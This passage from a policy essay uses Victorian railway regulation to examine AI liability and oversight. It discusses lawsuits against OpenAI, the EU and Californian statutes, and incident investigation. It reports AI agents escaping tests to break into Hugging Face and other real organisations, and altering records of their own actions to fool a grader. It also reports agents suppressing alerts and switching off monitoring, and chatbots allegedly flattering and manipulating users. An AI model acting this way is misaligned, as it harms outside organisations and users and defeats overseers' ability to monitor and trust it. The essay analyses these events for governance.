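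The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, give up the profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. It also wants each defendant to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation, and none of that money would go to Hugging Face. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled users would mean a penalty of $2.5 billion per defendant.

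Pennsylvania joined a group of 15 that demanded more openness from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Could Hugging Face claim damages?

Vicarious liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because the law does not treat software as a servant and an AI agent cannot be negligent. If Hugging Face sued, it would probably have to prove that people at OpenAI had been careless in designing, monitoring or restarting the test. OpenAI's own account would help it do so, because it describes the warning signs in May and the missing monitors.

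A negligence claim would also be difficult because Hugging Face would mostly be seeking the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, and American courts often refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but it is aimed at people who break in on purpose, and OpenAI would argue that nobody there intended the attack. Courts have yet to settle whether a company intends what its agents do when they break its instructions.

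### The chatbot cases

Most pending lawsuits against AI developers allege that chatbots harmed people. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot when California filed its case, according to Boone. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of breaking product liability law, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Kentucky has also sued over chatbots, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would follow Kentucky's approach.

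Families and users have also sued OpenAI. Two campaigning law groups filed seven suits in California in November 2025, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar case, alleging that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week. In another suit, a woman says OpenAI knew that the man stalking her was dangerous while ChatGPT fed his delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

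These plaintiffs have an advantage over Hugging Face because OpenAI both developed the model and sold it to the public. They can argue that OpenAI sold a defective product, which in many American states means they need not prove ordinary negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar claim proceed against another chatbot company, Character Technologies. OpenAI can still dispute the cause of the harm. The user's own decision usually comes between the chatbot's words and a death, and the user may have been ill long before opening the program. Internal evidence of rushed testing would show carelessness, but it would not settle whether the chatbot caused the death.

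Naming Altman puts a senior decision-maker at personal risk, which Victorian prosecutors hardly ever managed to do with railway directors. Florida will have to show what he himself did or said, because running the company does not by itself make him liable for all its wrongs.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

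The Directive also helps claimants who need evidence that only the developer holds. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

A European family bringing a case like those over ChatGPT could use these rules, since they cover death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Hugging Face could not use them, because only individuals can claim and the Directive does not cover damage to data used for professional purposes. The internal model behind most of the attack was also never on the market.

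Developers also keep some defences. One covers defects that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed, much like the flaw in the Midland Railway's wheel, though member states may exclude this defence. Another covers defects that resulted from obeying a legal requirement. A developer that followed a detailed official rule could therefore avoid paying for the harm that resulted, as Captain Galton feared. European law on AI mostly requires developers to assess and reduce risks without prescribing how, so few are likely to be able to use this defence.

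The Directive leaves out fault-based claims, such as a claim by a business harmed by someone's carelessness. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Each country's own law still governs them.

### What the statutes require

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand that a developer fix a problem, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money would not go to the people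 harmed.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That could put much of the Hugging Face attack outside the Act, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The Commission has a stronger argument about the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act describes such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and agents that escape from a laboratory do not easily fit that description.

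California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Each must write and publish its own framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company these duties cover, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

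In an early dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Because the standard is the developer's own framework, such disputes can depend on how the company worded its promises. A company that promises little also has fewer commitments it could violate, so the law relies partly on public pressure to make the frameworks worthwhile.

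SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some agents did alter records of their own actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to fool the marking program, not people. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

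The Unfair Competition Law gave Bonta a way around that gap. It can also cover breaches of other laws, including SB 53, because it treats an unlawful business practice as a separate violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the events of July.

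The federal government could override these state laws, a power known as pre-emption. A proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, according to the California Attorney General. That November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose another such ban, Bloomberg Government reported. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot itself repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

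A federal ban on state AI laws would probably threaten California's suit over Hugging Face less than it would threaten SB 53. The suit uses general laws on business practices and nuisance, which also apply to paint makers and shops, whereas a ban would most naturally target statutes written for AI, such as SB 53. The outcome would depend on the ban's wording.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the break-in.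 The earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months.

An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. In the incident with the widest effects, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems.

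Anthropic said that both companies could have prevented the incidents by checking the connections and monitoring the tests, but that it would fix the problems as if it alone were responsible. Because that statement was about repairs, a court would still have to decide what each company owed if a victim sued. Anthropic had chosen to run the models without their usual safeguards, and Irregular's environment had failed to contain them.

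In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It thought the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they had written so in their reasoning. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after its researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. They found that making the real setting clearer did little to stop Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the package, until the evidence became unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their tasks.

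This moved some responsibility from the people who set up the test to those who had trained the model. Anthropic had done both, but a developer and a deployer in separate companies would have had a strong interest in opposite conclusions. The September assessment is more persuasive because it rests on experiments instead of the model's account of itself, but it is still the company's judgement of its own product.

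Anthropic also missed an incident in its first search. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, it found a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The prospect of an outside investigation therefore helped to uncover an incident before METR began work.

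METR's terms at Anthropic are broader than they were at OpenAI. Its investigators can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may give them confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks at first, and either side can decline to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary.

### Who has a right to look

The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest legal right to inspect a frontier model. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and may appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But these powers apply only within the limits of the AI Act, so the Office may have trouble demanding access to a research model that no customer has ever used.

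The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 without statutory powers. It tests models that developers agree to provide, and a developer that refuses breaks no law. The Institute depends on goodwill, much as the railway inspectors did before 1871.

On 4 August the Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the Institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its usual safeguards, and in this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A government body had therefore made some of the decisions that led to the incident, though a private company had trained the model.

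| Body | What it may examine | By right or by consent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, and models on the European market | By right, with fines for refusal |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers provide | By consent |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Material that OpenAI supplied on seven agreed questions | By consent; OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic | Wide access to transcripts and staff | By consent, for eight weeks at first |
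| California Attorney General | Information he demands by subpoena | By right, though he says OpenAI supplied little |

A subpoena is a legal right, but it can work slowly. Bonta sent his on 30 September and by mid-November was complaining in court about the answers. If the lawsuit goes ahead, he can obtain documents and question witnesses through the court, including on the subjects that OpenAI kept out of the METR inquiry.

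Meanwhile, OpenAI has paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitors on all training and testing that gives tools to models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures directly address what went wrong, but monitors can fail too. According to Bonta, as reported by Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

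No regulator ordered any of these measures. OpenAI could relax them when competition increases, unless it writes them into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow or a Californian judge orders them.

### Waymo and the power to stop

In the same month that Bonta sued OpenAI, another Californian agency restricted an AI company without going to court. Waymo needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate and test its driverless taxis. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covered the permits for both its public service and its driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

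California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway operations after three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another apparently tried to get around a police traffic stop. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department based this finding on the danger to construction workers and did not have to wait for an injury. Waymo cannot return to the freeways until it shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

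Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, although the department has authority only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

OpenAI needed no comparable permit to test its agents, so California had nothing to suspend. The state sued four months after the attack and must persuade a judge before it can make OpenAI change anything. With Waymo, the restriction came first, and the company has to prove its cars are fit to return.

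The permits had not prevented the incidents, however. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the department had imposed restrictions and accepted corrective measures before the same thing happened again in November. The permit system also suits problems that officials can describe simply. An inspector can tell whether a car has entered a closed lane and can understand a repair that stops it. OpenAI's agents got out by combining several previously unknown software faults, so an official who had examined the test in June might well have approved it.

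## What the railway record suggests for governing AI, and where the comparison fails

The railway record supports five propositions about governing frontier AI. Each faces a serious objection, and AI differs from a railway in ways that weaken all five.

### Investigators need a right of entry and a duty to publish

OpenAI chose the questions and the dates for the outside inquiry into its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A railway company could not do that after 1871, because the Board of Trade could order an inquiry into any reportable accident and had to publish the result.

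Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, proposes a similar approach for AI, modelled on air-crash investigation. Macrae uses "Blade Runners", the film characters who hunt down and destroy rogue androids, as the name for a style of governance that works in secret to find and punish the one part that broke a standard. "Tin kickers" is slang for air-crash investigators, who study the whole system, from the technology up to the regulator. They ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time, involve everyone concerned but keep control of the findings, and do not assign blame or liability. Such an investigator would ask why OpenAI's leaders had not grasped the warnings from May when they restarted the hacking tests, and why the company had set tasks that may have been impossible.

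*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes the powers of America's air-crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, whose staff can travel to the site, read flight logs and maintenance records, and interview employees. The AI equivalents would be the agents' transcripts, the training records and the model itself, which the outside researchers at OpenAI could not run. Europe's AI Act goes only part of the way. It requires companies to investigate serious incidents, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), nothing specifically requires AI providers to report what they find.

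An investigator also needs to hear about accidents that hurt nobody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence since 1976 (Bauranov, *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, 2026). AI companies' staff and customers would need a similar way to report them.

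Legal powers can make witnesses less candid, as Thomas Milner Gibson warned MPs in 1865. The RAC Foundation (2018), a British motoring research charity, describes an accident investigator's office as a "safe space" where people must feel able to be honest. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating reports of AI incidents from liability, and keeping operators, regulators and investigators apart. It warns that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicise them. But Hugging Face might need an investigator's evidence to win damages. One compromise would keep witnesses' statements out of court but let claimants demand the original logs. The 1842 Act protected railway companies' accident returns in much the same way.

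The harder objection is that an honest, published inquiry may change nothing. The NTSB cannot make rules. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it made 33 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB judged 11 of the replies unacceptable. The FAA had not agreed to require a cockpit system that, according to the NTSB's chair, could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. Technology companies have also ignored investigators. Macrae notes that Tesla did not acknowledge their recommendations after a fatal crash in 2016.

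America's nuclear regulator can both investigate an accident and change the rules. That solves the problem of ignored advice, but it can leave officials judging their own earlier decisions, as William Yolland did after the Tay Bridge fell. Independence may also be harder to protect in the United States now. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a ninety-year arrangement under which Congress could shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

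### Lawsuits work where victims can sue, prove the cause and collect

Damages probably made railway companies more careful with passengers, who could sue, could often prove negligence from the crash itself, and could expect the company to pay. Few people harmed by AI have all three advantages. The families suing OpenAI over its chatbot will struggle to prove that it caused a death, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the AI Act gives European citizens no right to sue under it.

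Carelessness may be easier to prove than the cause. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already count in American negligence law, because courts ask what was reasonable as well as what was usual. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by operating it without a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that other laboratories had also lost control of their agents. It already had monitors and would have to explain why it did not run them.

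Collecting damages would be hardest after a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the owners can lose only $50 billion, so their expected cost is $0.5 billion a year. They would lose money by spending $1 billion a year to remove the risk, although the public would gain far more than $1 billion.

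Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, borrows a remedy from nuclear power. When an event caused catastrophic losses or easily could have, the developer of the frontier model would be liable even if nobody had been careless, and victims would not have to work out whether to sue a deployer instead. The law would cap the developer's liability in return, and would require it to buy insurance. Trout thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than take more care. With a $200 billion cap, an insurer covering the risk in the example would need to charge at least $2 billion a year, so spending $1 billion to remove the risk would become worthwhile.

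Trout also expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium replaces a distant loss, which they may dismiss, with a bill they must pay now. Insurers might also act as inspectors. American nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to examine power plants. An institute run by the nuclear industry once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing the warnings the two had ignored to the utility's board and the regulator.

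Victorian boiler insurance partly supports compulsory insurance for AI developers. Insured boilers had a good record, but too few owners bought cover, which a compulsory scheme would fix. Pricing AI insurance would be harder, because insurers had data on boilers, which exploded every year, but have no record of AI catastrophes. If the premium barely changed with the developer's conduct, the developer would save little by being careful, as opponents of the railways' insurance funds had feared. Trout replies that the lack of data would push insurers to study causes and inspect closely, and that they could be strict because they would have to pool their money instead of competing for customers. This is plausible, but the comparison with nuclear plants is limited because AI models change much faster.

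Kierans and colleagues add that a cap on liability does not limit the harm, and that victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap. So insurance and lawsuits cannot replace regulation, and Trout does not claim that they can. In *The Board of Trade and the regulatory state* (2024), Perri 6 and Eva Heims dispute the usual view that regulators replace enforcement by the courts. Victorian passengers kept suing railway companies as the Board of Trade's powers grew.

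### Disclosure can come before compulsion

Sixteen years before Parliament let the Board order railway companies to install interlocking, it made them report where they had installed it. California's SB 53 also relies on disclosure, but each AI developer describes its safety measures in its own words, so outsiders cannot easily compare companies. With a form like the Board's, every developer would report the same figures, such as the share of agent runs that were monitored and the number of times an agent escaped from a test. A figure for unmonitored runs, like the Board's figure for miles run without continuous brakes, would have shown that OpenAI was not using its monitors on its hacking tests.

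The block system suggests that the most important safeguard might be to confirm that conditions are safe instead of assuming it. The system replaced the railway policeman's guess that the line was clear with confirmation from the next signalman. AI tests have relied on similar guesses, as when Anthropic and its contractor ran theirs without properly checking that the models were offline.

An AI equivalent of the block system would give an agent access to a network, a password or another machine only after something outside the agent had confirmed that the test environment was sealed and that a monitor was working. It would stop the agent if either confirmation lapsed. A further safeguard, modelled on interlocking, would be software that prevents a test from starting while the monitor is off.

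Developers could build much of this with existing security methods. But railway safety rules did not have to deal with machines that could find ways around them, whereas OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting previously unknown software faults. If a law required a particular monitor, newer models might soon be able to defeat it.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend a more flexible method, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Energy and transport companies began writing safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s raised doubts about whether design rules made developers think about safety as a whole. In one example, a developer must argue that its model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.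 The developer can choose its own safeguards, but must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a set margin. This largely addresses Captain Galton's worry that rules about equipment would hold back improvement.

Safety cases are hard to check. Anyone could test the Royal Commission's rule that trains should stop within 500 yards by braking a train and measuring the distance, but nobody can observe a one-in-ten-million risk. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and that critics think safety cases create false confidence. For now, lawmakers have a stronger case for requiring simple measures, such as checking that a test is offline, than for requiring proof that a model is safe.

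Block working and brakes became compulsory about thirty years after Galton's report on the accidents of 1856. Safety changes could come faster in AI for technical reasons. Railway companies had to alter thousands of carriages and keep them compatible with those of neighbouring companies. Bauranov points out that robotaxi companies can send out fixes as software, that their vehicles keep records investigators can replay, and that Waymo alone provides more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides.

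Even so, robotaxis keep having the same kind of accident. In October 2023 another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi ran her over, then dragged her 20 feet as it pulled to the side. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. Eight months later a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and kept going, pushing the barrier along five parked vehicles.

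Bauranov wants the American road-safety regulator to be able to order every operator to test for a hazard as soon as one company's cars have shown it. Each company would have to prove by a deadline that it had fixed the problem, but could choose its own fix, much as railway companies chose their own brakes. That could plausibly cut the delay from decades to months for faults that are easy to describe. But the regulator would need new powers from Congress, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

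The main argument against starting with disclosure is that people get hurt in the meantime. The Board had published returns on brakes for more than ten years before the Armagh accident. For a sufficiently dangerous model, even a delay of months could be too long. A public list of missing safeguards would also help attackers, so a regulator would probably have to keep some details confidential.

### Blaming the nearest person hides faults of management

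Magistrates jailed railwaymen for collisions that short staffing and bad timetables did much to cause. When an AI system fails, the person nearest the failure may be a user who trusted a wrong answer, an employee of the deployer, or someone supervising a group of agents. Macrae observes that people already blame individual operators when complex AI systems fail, and cites the prosecution of the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018.

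Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people usually knew about the hazards, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. In their view, much current AI safety work passes responsibility to front-line developers and users, because it gives them tools to spot failures but does not change the organisation's deadlines and incentives.

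A person supervising AI agents can be given more work than one person can do. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 3,900 a day over the 18 days that the outside researchers examined. A person who read one a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so reading them all would have taken more than eight people doing nothing else. If a company gave that job to one person and he missed the message that mattered, calling him careless would be as unhelpful as it was with an exhausted signalman.

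Companies can also blame the model. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, concentrates on avoiding implementation failures, a focus that encourages readers to look for technical causes. If an entry records only that an agent broke its instructions, readers don't learn who gave it an impossible task or turned off the monitors.

But sometimes the nearest person is the right one to hold responsible. Some users deliberately get round a model's safeguards, and a business might give an agent access to its payroll against the developer's advice. If the developer always paid for the harm, users and businesses would have little reason to be careful. Trout reviews research suggesting that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more about the models than operators do. On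 that basis, a developer should answer for more of the harm as its models need less supervision. An inquiry that blamed a chief executive instead of someone lower down, and stopped there, could still leave the causes unexamined, so Macrae wants investigators to leave blame out entirely.

### State approval can become a shield

English judges excused railway companies from paying for many fires because Parliament had authorised steam engines. *The Inspector's Dilemma* (Stanley, 2021) describes a wider version of this problem, in which inspectors become more responsible for companies' decisions the more advice they give. After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, the contractor Rydon told the public inquiry that it had relied on building control officers to check for fire safety problems and "did regard it as building control's responsibility to raise concerns".

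American steamboat crews had a similar excuse. An 1852 law set detailed standards for boilers but did not ban racing. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, crews involved in a disaster could therefore argue that they had complied with the law.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is a safe harbour, a law that protects a company from certain claims if it follows an approved standard. Kierans and colleagues suggest something close to this, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and a cap on liability would encourage developers to take part. Such a certificate could go out of date quickly. If an official approved a monitoring method in January and a new model could evade it by June, the people the model harmed would bear losses until the certificate was updated.

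Pre-emption could have the same effect. If Congress barred states from regulating AI and imposed few duties of its own, developers might argue that it had also taken away the ordinary right to sue, and judges might agree, as Victorian judges did in the case of the burned woods. Congress could avoid that by stating that compliance with federal rules counts as evidence of care but does not defeat a claim.

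Fewer developers would volunteer to meet an approved standard if those that spent heavily to do so faced the same lawsuits as those that did not. Separate state laws also have drawbacks. Bauranov argues that American states compete for driverless-vehicle companies by making their rules permissive, so that the weakest rules in effect become the national standard. A strong federal law that replaced state laws could make people safer.

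Governments can also use the fear of sharing responsibility as an excuse for doing little. Stanley quotes the Tay Bridge inquiry's warning against "the unreal and elusive responsibility of a public office". Nine years after that inquiry, the Board could only advise, so the children at Armagh travelled on a train whose brakes did not meet its conditions.

### Where AI differs from a railway

Similar railway accidents kept happening, so later ones showed whether a remedy had worked. All five propositions depend partly on learning from harm. If an AI model helped someone release a lethal virus, or if people permanently lost control of it, the first disaster could be the worst and might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

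Kroll and colleagues disagree, saying that talk of AI as an existential risk distracts from how real systems fail, and that safety science already has most of the tools needed. They have a point, since smaller failures can give warning. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But small failures are a useful warning only if the large one resembles them. It may not, which is a reason to check dangerous models before anyone uses them, as the Board could check new passenger lines before they opened from 1842.

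Such checks would be harder with AI. A company could not build a railway without an Act of Parliament and miles of visible earthworks. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Models also change within months. *Boiler Wrecks* gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, which would have covered models that both took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, so the law would have stopped covering new models of the same size. The inquiry into iron bridges after the Dee accident took two years, and an AI inquiry of that length might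 report on a model that nobody used any more.

A cracked rail endangered the trains that ran over it, but a flaw in a popular AI model is present in every copy, in many countries at once. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm spread over many deployments as an unsolved problem. Shared flaws also weaken insurance, because an insurer relies on its customers not all having accidents at the same time. British law covered almost everything a British railway did, whereas a developer in California can cause harm in France without sending any staff there.

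The damage from an AI accident could also exceed what any company can pay. The damages for the New Cross collision hurt the Brighton line, but it could afford them. Trout's proposal assumes that an AI developer might not survive its worst accident.

Someone investigating an AI incident may be able to rerun parts of it, which the railway inspectors could not do. After the Clayton Tunnel accident, Captain Tyler had to decide which of two signalmen to believe. Anthropic reran parts of its incidents with altered evidence and revised its view as a result. An independent investigator with access to the model could do the same.

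### Other precedents, and doubts about all of them

Some writers think nuclear power is a better guide, because its regulators and insurers had to prepare for rare disasters that might be too large for anyone to pay for. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons and arms control. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Several of these objections apply less to railways, which were also private and useful to almost everyone, though railways were even easier to detect than reactors.

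*Boiler Wrecks* compares AI to steamboats rather than railways. An 1838 law let American judges appoint local inspectors, who each decided for themselves what was safe. In 1852 at least 70 people died in an accident on the Hudson steamboat *Henry Clay*, which carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress passed stricter rules 33 days later but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 a badly repaired boiler exploded on the overcrowded *Sultana*, killing an estimated 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service with uniform qualifications for inspectors until 1871. The article concludes that AI needs central, expert oversight that can adapt as the technology changes. This is consistent with the British evidence, though the Board of Trade had a central staff of engineers from the start and still could not make companies fit brakes.

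The same article lists America's 1906 food and drug laws among those that failed to prevent the harms they targeted. It also warns against rules that do harm themselves, citing Britain's Red Flag Acts, which required someone to walk ahead of a steam vehicle on the road. A reader who starts from those Acts will worry about overregulating AI, while one who starts from the *Sultana* will worry about weak inspection. People can choose a precedent to suit a conclusion they have already reached, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that rests on a single precedent, including the railways.

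The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) looks at medicines, food, transport, finance and energy, and accepts that AI has no perfect analogue. *Beyond Training* finds that no historical model offers a complete template. Hatz argues that an analogy can still be useful without a close match, because it can supply ideas, make ambitious policies seem possible, or show why a policy that worked elsewhere would fail. The 500-yard stopping rule helps in the last of these ways, since trying to write an equivalent for AI shows how much researchers still cannot measure.
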